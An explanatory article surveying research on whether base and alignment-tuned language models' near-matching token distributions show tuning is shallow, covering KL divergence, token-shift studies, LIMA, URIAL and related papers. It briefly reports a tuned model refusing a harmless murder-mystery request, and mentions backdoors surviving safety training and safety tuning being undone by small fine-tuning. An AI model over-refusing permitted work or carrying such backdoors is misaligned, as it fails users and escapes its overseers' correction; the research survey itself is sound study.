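# Whether near-identical token distributions can show that alignment tuning is shallow

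## Background: comparing a model before and after alignment tuning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. This stage, pretraining, yields the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train it further, on example answers and on feedback about its own answers, until it behaves as an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The further training is alignment tuning, and its product is the tuned model. (Many papers call it the "aligned" model, a name that assumes the tuning did its job.)

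A model normally has the same vocabulary before and after alignment tuning, so researchers can give both versions the same text and compare their predictions at every position. The top prediction is usually the same. Some researchers conclude from this that alignment tuning is shallow, while others accept the measurement but reject that conclusion.

### Tokens, distributions and decoding

Language models process tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein.

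Given the preceding text, called the context, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four tokens and the context "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Decoding turns these probabilities into a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so here it yields "all" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up in about 44 runs out of 100 and "the" in about 33. Developers mostly sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. They also adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.5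 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding.

Two models can match under greedy decoding but differ under sampling. If a base model and a tuned model both rank "all" first, greedy decoding produces the same token from either. But in the textbook's example, more than half of all samples are some other token, and we can't tell how often each of those appears just from knowing that both models rank "all" first.

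After decoding picks a token, that token joins the context, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of "the" is 0.77 after "So long and thanks for all", but it would presumably be close to zero after "So long and thanks for your". An answer of several hundred tokens repeats this step several hundred times, and each step depends on all the earlier ones. Two models with very similar distributions can therefore produce very different answers if their tokens differ at one early position.

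### The two stages of alignment tuning

A base model makes a poor assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a user asks a base model a question, it tends to repeat the question, generate more questions, add loosely related background, or answer in a form that people do not much like. A model may respond in these ways even when it knows the answer. For example, questions on the web often appear in lists, where another question is a good prediction of the next text.

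Alignment tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, sometimes called instruction tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, but the text is new. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to reduce that loss. Supervised fine-tuning therefore acts directly on token distributions, raising the probability of whatever tokens the example responses contain, including greetings and list markers.

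The second stage is learning from feedback. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same instruction, and developers train the model towards the preferred one, often using a separate reward model trained to predict such preferences. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user asking how to embezzle money, where the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one begins to explain how. People judge the response as a whole rather than its individual tokens, so the training procedure has to find which changes in the token distribution lead to better answers.

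RLHF often includes a penalty that grows as the model's distribution moves away from that of a reference model, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers use this penalty to keep the model close to its earlier version while improving its ratings, so a small measured difference between the two partly reflects the training method.

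Many current models go through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The feedback comes from an automatic check of the final answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, rather than from human preferences. Researchers differ on whether to count this as alignment. Several of the newest token-by-token comparisons use models trained this way, and a finding about mathematical reasoning may not carry over to refusals.

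### Measuring how far two distributions differ

The simplest comparison checks whether both models rank the same token first. The result is easy to understand, but the comparison discards nearly everything else in the two distributions.

KL divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) uses all of it. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens, the definition is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) ),

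where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In words: for each token, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and average these logarithms with P's probabilities as the weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

A vocabulary of two tokens, "Yes" and "No", is enough to show how the two measures can give different results. The figures below are invented.

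| | Base model (Yes / No) | Tuned model (Yes / No) | Same token first? | D(tuned‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, same favourite | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.10 | yes | 0.226 nats |
| Tiny shift, new favourite | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | no | 0.0008 nats |

The KL divergence of 0.226 is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139. In that row, tuning cut the probability of "No" from 40% to 10%, but a test that compares only the top-ranked tokens shows no change. In the other row, tuning barely changed the probabilities and the KL divergence is about 280 times smaller, yet the same test counts a disagreement because the top-ranked token changed.

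KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so a KL figure is hard to interpret unless its direction is stated. With the base model's probabilities as the weights, the upper row gives 0.311 nats instead of 0.226, because "No", the token that tuning suppressed, has a weight of 0.4 rather than 0.1. An author studying the text the tuned model is likely to produce will weight by the tuned model, while one studying the text that tuning suppressed has reason to weight by the base model.

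A large KL divergence does not show that a position matters, either. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a search for the positions where two models disagree most. The search estimated KL divergence from the 20 most probable tokens and adjusted for positions where both models were merely uncertain. It found places where the models' answers fork, but most of the differences were low-level, such as whether a formula is enclosed in single or double dollar signs.

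### Scoring two models along one text

If each model writes its own answer to a question, the answers soon differ. After that, there are no common positions to compare, because the tenth token of one answer, for example, has a different context from the tenth token of the other.

Researchers avoid this problem by scoring both models along a fixed reference text. At each position, they give both models the same question and the same preceding tokens of the reference text, then record each model's distribution over the next token. They then add the reference text's own next token, regardless of which token either model preferred, and move to the next position. Pretraining uses the same method, usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). Token agreement is the share of positions at which the base model and the tuned model rank the same token first under these conditions.

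The reference text is very often the tuned model's own greedy answer. Lin and colleagues used this kind of text and asked, at each position, what would happen if the base model took over for only the next token. The base model's token is never added to the context, so an odd choice at position 3 does not affect position 4.

Token agreement measures whether the base model would choose the same next token as the tuned model, given all the tokens the tuned model has already written. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the key word in the answer is "Chihuahua", and both models rank it first. They also observe that the base model can generate the answer fluently from the opening "Thank you for asking! The". This is good evidence that the knowledge was there before tuning. But given only the question, the base model might well have produced a second question and never reached the position where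 "Chihuahua" was the obvious next word.

Other reference texts are possible. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports the KL divergence between a base model and its reinforcement-trained counterpart along answers from each of them. In both cases the divergence was largest near the start of the answer and fell sharply afterwards, so that pattern did not depend on which of the two models wrote the reference text. *Features as Rewards* (2026) computes the KL divergence along each answer using the probabilities of the model that wrote it as the weights. The reference can also be a text that neither model wrote, taken from a dataset.

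### Which models outsiders can compare

Computing token agreement requires at least the top-ranked token from both models at every position of a chosen text, and computing KL divergence also requires the token probabilities. Anyone with suitable hardware can get this data from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. For closed models, outsiders depend on what the company's interface returns, which may be only text.

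OpenAI's interface illustrates the difficulty. According to the company's reference page, *Create chat completion*, support for individual parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error message that users of the GPT-5 series can expect when they request token probabilities: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Even if the interface returned these probabilities, the comparison would also require the base model, which companies rarely offer for their flagship assistants.

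Public evidence therefore comes mostly from open-weight pairs. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists 120 pairs in which the same organisation released both the base and the tuned model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But the most detailed token-level studies use small models. Lin and colleagues' comparison across three pairs used models with about 7 billion parameters (individual weights), while the largest model families now extend to trillions. Developers of the largest closed models could check whether those models show the same pattern, but outsiders mostly cannot.

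### The disputed inference

The argument itself fits in three lines:

1. Along the same text, the base model and the tuned model rank the same token first at most positions.
2. So alignment tuning changed the model little.
3. So alignment is shallow.

Lin and colleagues made the first large measurement of this kind and found that the base and tuned models agreed at 77.7% of positions. They took this as direct support for the idea that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies their procedure to models trained on reasoning tasks and finds that GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the base model's distribution substantially less than supervised fine-tuning does. It interprets this as a more precise form of alignment. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference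 between base and tuned models is in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may not be so superficial.

The observation in line 1 is a measurement, and there is little reason to doubt it for the model pairs tested so far. The first problem is in line 2, which treats the number of changed positions as the amount of change. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what a few changed positions can do. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters generate answers jointly with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Where the two models ranked different tokens first, the answer used the trained model's token. Everywhere else, the base model sampled as usual. The trained model's tokens made up about 4% of the text.

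On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the base model alone was right in 10.00% of attempts, the trained model in 19.32%, and the mixture in 18.44%. The mixture's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model alone, although the base model supplied 96% of the mixture's tokens. Each token from the trained model became part of the context from which the base model continued.

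Both sides can use this result. A defender of the inference can argue that a base model which needs so little help must already have had most of the ability. A critic can answer that a change at 4% of positions nearly doubled the accuracy, so it is odd to call the help "little". They agree on the measurements but disagree partly because different authors use "shallow", the word in line 3, for different properties of a model.

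## Stating the claim: five things "shallow" can mean

Papers that call alignment tuning shallow, or superficial, make at least five different claims, often without distinguishing them. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls alignment by post-training (all training after pretraining) "fundamentally shallow". Its evidence is that safety tuning acts mainly on the first few output tokens, that it relies on a small fraction of the model's neurons, that a single direction in the activations can control refusal, and that 10 training examples can be enough to break it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) more cautiously describes the finding about the first few tokens as closely related to the idea that tuning changes only the surface form of answers, and leaves the deeper connection to future work.

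The five claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few output positions change | The two models' distributions nearly match at most positions | The tuned model often picks tokens that the base model ranks low |
| The changes come early in the answer | The distributions differ at the start and match later | The distributions still differ deep into the answer |
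| Tuning adds style, not knowledge | A prompt or a few examples get the same performance from the base model | The tuned model solves tasks that no cheap adaptation of the base model can solve |
| Little changes inside the model | An edit to one layer or a few weights reproduces the tuned behavior | Internal activations differ widely, even where the outputs match |
| The effect is easy to undo | A little further training brings back the base model's behavior | The tuned behavior survives extensive further training |

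### How the claims come apart

How many positions change depends on the training method. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for one training recipe and more than 83% for another. *Rebellious Student* (2026) used the same measure and found that two methods kept the model close to the base model at most positions. A third method, which encourages exploration, shifted far more positions and often promoted tokens to which the base model had given very low probability.

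Even if tuning changes few positions, they need not come early. Suppose tuning changes 10 tokens in a 200-token answer. Token agreement is 95% whether those are the first 10 tokens or 10 scattered through the text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far safety tuning lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 for the baseline method and 9.0 for a method that trains in stages. With natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less likely. So safety tuning can affect tokens well past the opening, and even the baseline had some effect there.

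A few changed positions can also reflect new knowledge. If further training teaches a model who won an election held after its pretraining data ended, its answer may change only in the winner's name. Token agreement would be high even though the change isn't stylistic. *ADEPT* (2025) applied Lin and colleagues' procedure to continual pretraining, which trains a model on text from a new field to add knowledge, and still described the resulting token shift as "notably efficient".

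A small change to a model can also have a large effect on its output. An instruction to answer in French changes almost every token without changing any weights. So when researchers trace refusal to a few components, they learn about the model's internals but not how much its answers changed. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that such findings suggest some refusal behavior is modular, but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

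Fine-tuning can also produce a narrow change that is very hard to remove. A backdoor, for example, is a behavior that is trained into a model and appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On ordinary text, a model with a backdoor can match the original almost everywhere. Yet *Beyond Safe Data* cites work in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. The paper lists this as evidence that safety training is shallow, which is also a fair reading.

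### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its critics

The claim about style and knowledge has the longest published history. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named it the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the base model can already produce many kinds of text, and tuning selects the kind that suits an assistant. The paper adds the corollary that, if the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

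*LIMA* tested the corollary by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its answer as equal to or better than that of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. A critical forum post, *MetaAI*, notes that the model won outright in 18% of these comparisons and lost in 57%. The post also criticizes the paper for including no standard benchmark tests, so that its main result shows only which answers people liked.

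In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) ran the missing benchmarks on base models from three families, fine-tuned on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising with more data, roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D the number of examples and b a constant fitted to the results. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. They also sorted the models' mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting mistakes leveled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis would suggest, but reasoning mistakes kept falling.

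One of their comparisons is a particular problem for LIMA. They trained one copy of a Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when they asked GPT-4o which answers were better, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. So an assistant can do well on a preference test because of its manner, even when most of its answers are wrong.

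Lambert agrees with LIMA that the base model determines most of what the final model can do and that post-training draws it out, but objects to calling this superficial. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of reasoning tests, partly because of the "format" itself. Post-training has also grown. For DeepSeek R1, a well-known reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying base model, and developers have since scaled this stage up considerably. Lambert now expects even the milder view, that post-training draws out existing ability, to hold only for lighter training than frontier models receive.

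Rising scores do not by themselves refute the hypothesis, though. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already reachable behaviors more likely from training that extends what the model can reach. A jump in GSM8K accuracy could come from either. Fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each have both effects. Good demonstrations may teach a model behavior it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for leaving the base model may only amplify what was there.

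Raghavendra and colleagues have better evidence about knowledge in the narrow sense. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's data ended, so pretraining could not have supplied the facts. They found that a model post-trained for reasoning was better at learning and using those facts. But most people don't count teaching recent news as alignment tuning, so this result is stronger evidence against a sweeping version of the hypothesis than against LIMA's.

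### Task complexity: how much information does tuning need to add?

Part of the trouble is that LIMA never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity. For them, a task T has a set of inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over inputs drawn from that distribution. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is then the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches the target:

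C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret English, plan a solution and calculate. The conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights, θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

Here P_θ is the program with access to the weights. The first quantity minus the second is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program can score highly if it has access to a pretrained model.

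No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs, whose lengths are upper bounds on the minimum. Each program is a Python script that contains a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. The researchers compress the prompts and examples using the model's own predictions, so text to which the model already assigns high probability takes very few bits.

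The programs were tiny compared with the terabytes of text used to pretrain such models. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

This definition does much to reconcile LIMA with Raghavendra and colleagues. The critics took the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a few examples. But the definition includes a target score, so reaching a moderate target can take little information and reaching a higher one much more. In the GSM8K result, gaining the last six percentage points required a program about 275 times as long. The definition also puts prompts, small datasets and small weight changes on one scale, whereas earlier authors had treated each as a separate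 argument for superficiality.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics, and about 25 million for instruction following. The post-trained version improved little beyond about 10,000 bits. Post-training thus shortened the program roughly 500-fold in mathematics and 2,500-fold in instruction following. Some of this reduction may come from the post-training data, which included training material for both tests.

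The best achievable score rose too. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, it went from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics. No program tested raised the pretrained model's score to 82.8%, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis. But the experiments give only upper bounds on program length, so a short program that does this may exist.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately leave open how short a program must be, and how high the score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Program length also doesn't measure how many tokens change. A very short program, such as the instruction to answer in French, can change many tokens.

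The largest gap is that they tested no safety task. They call their models "adapted" rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion with the safety literature. A more basic problem is that the score is an average. Suppose a short program gets a model to refuse harmful requests 99.9% of the time. At a target of 99.9%, the task counts as solved, even if the remaining 0.1% are the most dangerous requests, or an attacker can find one of them and repeat it. A commenter on *MetaAI* makes a similar distinction between getting good responses from a model 99.7% of the time and being 99.7% confident that it will be safe whatever anyone asks it.

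Program length could still be useful here if the task were harmful. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using it to judge how much easier a released model makes such a task. If θ is the tuned model's weights, a short program for the harmful task would mean that the safety tuning is easy to get around.

### What a change to the final layer can reproduce

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did test safety, but they defined "superficial" differently. At each position, a language model's main layers turn the context into a vector h. A final layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for every token, and these scores determine the token distribution. Chen and colleagues froze the base model's main layers and trained only an adjustment ΔW to the final matrix, making the scores (W + ΔW)h. They trained ΔW to minimize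 the KL divergence between the tuned model's distribution and the adjusted base model's. They counted whatever ΔW could capture as superficial, because ΔW changes how the model selects tokens but not how it processes the context.

The table gives their results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Base model | Base model with new final layer | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
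| Answers both true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Harmful requests with a maximally harmful answer | 66% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over this model and a larger one, the new final layer recovered 58% of tuning's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. It also recovered all of the gain on harmful requests and on a separate test of toxic language. On harmful requests, the results were slightly weaker for Mistral, a model from another family, where the rate fell from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the tuned version. The new layer matched the tuned model's distributions almost perfectly over roughly the first 10 tokens of an answer, but less well later.

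In one example, a question asks for the total cost of some pastries, which is 204 + 160 + 330. The base model prefers a different token at 15 positions in the tuned model's answer. Most of these differences are in presentation, such as opening with "To" instead of a heading. With the new final layer, the base model adopts the step-by-step format and sets up the sum correctly, but gives the total as 894. The tuned model gives the correct total, 694. A count of changed positions gives that one digit the same weight as the opening "To".

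The safety result is striking but limited. A new final layer can produce refusals only if the main layers already separate harmful requests from others in some way, so the base model probably had that information before tuning. But the real tuning may have changed more than the final layer, since an imitation can work differently from the original. The test also used only 100 harmful requests, from the same dataset that had supplied 421 training questions. Zero failures in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

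Chen and colleagues also tested whether a related correction, which works on the base model's token scores, could repair a tuned model that further fine-tuning had made unsafe. The fine-tuning had raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%, and adding the correction lowered it to 8%. Safety that is easy to undo may therefore also be easy to restore, at least on this test.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to Chen and colleagues' definition. When they retrained only the final layer of Olmo3-7B, they got neither a short program nor a high score, and they see no reason why superficial changes should be limited to that layer. The final layer also has many weights, about 131 million in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Chen and colleagues call part of the improvement in mathematics deep because the final layer cannot capture it, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues count a similar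 improvement as superficial because a short program can produce it.

### Imitating tuned answers by prompting

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested whether prompts could make a base model answer like the tuned model without any change to the base model's weights. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models and two sets of open-ended questions, one on controversial topics and one mostly seeking advice or suggestions. To compare two answers, they divided the number of word stems that both contain by the number that appear in either.

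By this measure, two answers from the tuned Llama 2 to the same advice question had an average similarity of 0.34. With the best prompts, the base model reached 0.33. On controversial questions, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning captures the useful part of what a base model can already say without extending it, and they count this as further support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

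The comparison behind that conclusion favors the base model. The best prompts included a summary of the tuned model's own answer, which gave the base model much of the content it was supposed to supply. The base model's score is also for the closest of five attempts, while the tuned model's is an average over pairs. The results are reasonable evidence that the base model can produce such answers, but they don't show much about how often it would.

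Without special prompts, most of the base model's answers to the controversial questions took one side, while the tuned model's mostly presented both. Someone interested in what the model knows could call that a change of style, since the base model can argue either side, but for a user who asks the question once, it changes the substance of the answer. Word overlap is also a poor measure when a single token matters, since it would rate the answers 694 and 894 to the pastry question as almost identical.

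## Measuring token agreement: the procedure and its choices

Token agreement compares two models position by position, so it would at least register the wrong digit in that sum. But how much agreement researchers find depends on how they set up the comparison, and most have copied the set-up Lin and colleagues used in 2023.

### The original procedure

Lin and colleagues used 1,000 requests. Of these, 800 were ordinary, such as factual questions, coding tasks and requests for advice. The other 200 came from two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test a model's safety. For each request, the comparison had three steps:

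1. The tuned model wrote a complete answer by greedy decoding.
2. At every position, the base model received the request and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranked all tokens by probability.
3. The researchers looked up the tuned model's token in this ranking. Its place there is the base rank.

They called a position unshifted if the base rank was 1, marginal if it was 2 or 3, and shifted if it was greater than 3. They reasoned that a base model is still likely to sample a token ranked second or third, but rather unlikely to sample one ranked lower.

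On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 92.2% had a base rank of 3 or better, and the remaining 7.8% were shifted. The paper also compares three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 and its chat version, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and Mistral and its instruction-tuned version. It reports that 5 to 7% of positions were shifted in these pairs. The first pair involved RLHF and the other two only supervised fine-tuning, so the result does not depend on one training method.

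Many of the frequently shifted tokens are pleasantries ("Thank", "Hello", "glad") or the openings of lists ("Here", "1"). "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", introduces a closing reminder. Tokens from the tuned models' refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "cannot", "However" and "apolog", also shift often. Lin and colleagues count safety disclaimers among the stylistic tokens, which is questionable because a word like "cannot" may determine whether the user gets an answer at all, not just the answer's tone. Their finding that tuning mainly changes style therefore depends partly on classifying refusals as style.

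The difference between the models also shrank as the answer went on. KL divergence fell, and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose close to 1 near the end. The average base rank was below 5 soon after the fifth token. Lin and colleagues took this as further support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. An equally good explanation is that the next token becomes easier to predict as the context contains more of the tuned model's text.

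### Replacing the tuning with a prompt

If tuning changes so little, a good prompt might replace it. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method they call URIAL, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and puts the same text before every request. The text consists of general instructions and, in the standard version, three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all. The instructions tell the model to be helpful and honest and to avoid harmful content, and they allow it to decline controversial topics. In one of the sample exchanges, the assistant politely refuses to help a user hurt a friend who stole money.

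GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 harmful requests for safety. Across all six criteria, the base model with URIAL had a higher average than the tuned version for Mistral (4.63 against 4.44) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 (4.74 against 4.67), but a slightly lower average for the smaller Llama 2 (4.33 against 4.47).

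| Model | Base model, plain template | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not reported | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 1.50 | 4.96 | not reported | 5.00 |

The largest model scored 4.88 even with a single example, which was about renewable energy and contained no refusal. The written instructions probably caused most of that improvement. The smaller Llama 2 improved little when given ordinary examples without such instructions, scoring only 1.97.

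URIAL is better evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than the agreement figure, because with URIAL the base model writes its own answers. It shows that these base models can recognize many harmful requests and refuse them when a prompt asks for it. But similar average scores do not mean the prompted and tuned models refuse the same things. For instance, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the base model with URIAL offered ten. An average of 4.97 over 200 requests could also include one seriously harmful answer.

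### Whose text the models continue

Lin and colleagues used the tuned model's own answer as the reference text, so the base model predicted each token after the tuned model had chosen all the earlier ones, as in the "Chihuahua" example. Even if the base model gives "cannot" a high probability after "I'm sorry, but I", that doesn't show that it would have begun to refuse.

Their own results show how much this matters. They gave the base Llama 2 the same plain template in the token comparison as in the first column of the table above. The two models agreed at most positions along the tuned model's text. But when the base model had to write the whole answer, it scored 1.57 for safety and 3.05 for helpfulness, compared with 5.00 and 4.10 for the tuned model. Whenever base models wrote their own answers, the researchers also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared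 less likely, to keep the text from degenerating.

There are still good reasons to use the tuned model's text. *Sparse but Critical* treats it as a reference path that shows how the base model would have to change in order to imitate the tuned one. The paper also proves a general identity that gives the choice a precise meaning. Let P be the tuned model's distribution over whole answers and Q the base model's. Then

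D(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ D(Pₜ‖Qₜ) ],

where Pₜ and Qₜ are the two token distributions at position t, and E is the average over preceding texts sampled from the tuned model. In words: the KL divergence between whole answers is the sum of the average divergences at each position, provided that the tuned model supplies the text. Small differences at many positions therefore add up. Text sampled from the base model gives the divergence in the other direction, D(Q‖P).

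Token agreement along a greedy answer has no such link to whole answers. It uses one text instead of averaging over many sampled texts, and at each position it records only whether the tokens agree instead of measuring the divergence.

### Rank or probability

One of Lin and colleagues' examples shows how much can depend on a narrow margin. In reply to a question about who created Superman, the tuned Llama 2 calls Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster "two American comic book artists and writers". After the word "book", the two models give these probabilities:

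| Next token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "writers" | 58.21% | 45.42% |
| "cre" (as in "creators") | 16.42% | 3.29% |
| "artists" | 13.19% | 48.35% |
| "authors" | 5.95% | 2.77% |

The tuned model's first choice, "artists", is the base model's third choice, so the position is marginal. If two percentage points had moved from "artists" to "writers" in the tuned model, the position would have been unshifted, although the model's distribution would barely have changed. Over these four tokens, the KL divergence from the base to the tuned model is about 0.44 nats, most of it from "artists", whose probability more than tripled.

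The three classes also carry little information about actual probabilities. If a base model assigns 99.9% probability to its top token, its second-ranked token has at most 0.1%, yet a position where the tuned model picks that second token still counts as marginal.

*LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models' distributions differ more than their matching first choices suggest. It compared a stronger model trained for mathematics with a general model of 0.5 billion parameters on school-level word problems. The average KL divergence was 1.99 nats where the first choices differed and 0.166 where they matched, so on average a match indicates similar distributions. But in 10% of the matches the divergence was above 0.4 nats, well above the 0.226 nats in the invented "Yes" and "No" example.

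This comparison used two models of different sizes, which probably differ in other ways too, rather than a base model and its own tuned version. *Sparse but Critical* compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. It looked at the positions where the Jensen–Shannon divergence was above 0.1 (the maximum is about 0.69). Even at these positions, the trained model's top-ranked token was also the base model's top-ranked token about 30% of the time. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for one training recipe and more than 90% for the other.

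Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, fewer than a fifth of these high-divergence positions would count as "shifted", and the rest would be unshifted or marginal. Tuning can therefore change the probabilities a good deal at considerably more positions than a low shifted share suggests. Still, the same study found near-zero divergence at the large majority of positions, so measuring probabilities does not overturn the basic observation for these models.

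### Greedy or sampled answers

Greedy decoding always picks the tuned model's most probable token. If training had changed nothing, every position would be unshifted, so 100% is a natural reference point. But greedy decoding produces only one answer per request, while most users of a deployed assistant receive sampled answers. If a tuned model refuses a request in 95% of samples and complies in 5%, the greedy answer will probably be a refusal, and the comparison will then leave out the compliant answers.

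Sampled answers cover more of what the tuned model does, but they make base rank harder to interpret. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) runs a tuned model's answer through the base model and counts the generated tokens that the base model ranks below its top three. Suppose the two models are identical and both give 4% to a token in fifth place. Sampling will pick that token about once in every 25 attempts, and each pick will count as a shift. The measure thus combines the effect of tuning with the randomness of sampling. Comparing it with the base rank of the tuned model's first choice at the same positions would separate the two.

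*Sparse but Critical* avoids the problem by sampling 32 answers to each problem and comparing the full set of candidate tokens at every position, regardless of which token the model drew. Its main figures leave out the least probable tokens, as the sampler did when generating the answers. The researchers repeated the analysis with other cut-offs and with estimates of the complete distributions, and most positions still showed little change.

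### Requests and chat templates

Agreement also depends on how predictable the text is. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) repeated the comparison on Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (27 billion) and OLMo (7 billion). They used 200 questions each from a set of school mathematics problems, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Lin and colleagues' set. They grouped token positions by the probability the base model gave to its first choice. For Llama 2 on the mathematics problems, the base and tuned models disagreed more than 90% of the time where that probability was below 0.1. The models mostly agreed where it was very high.

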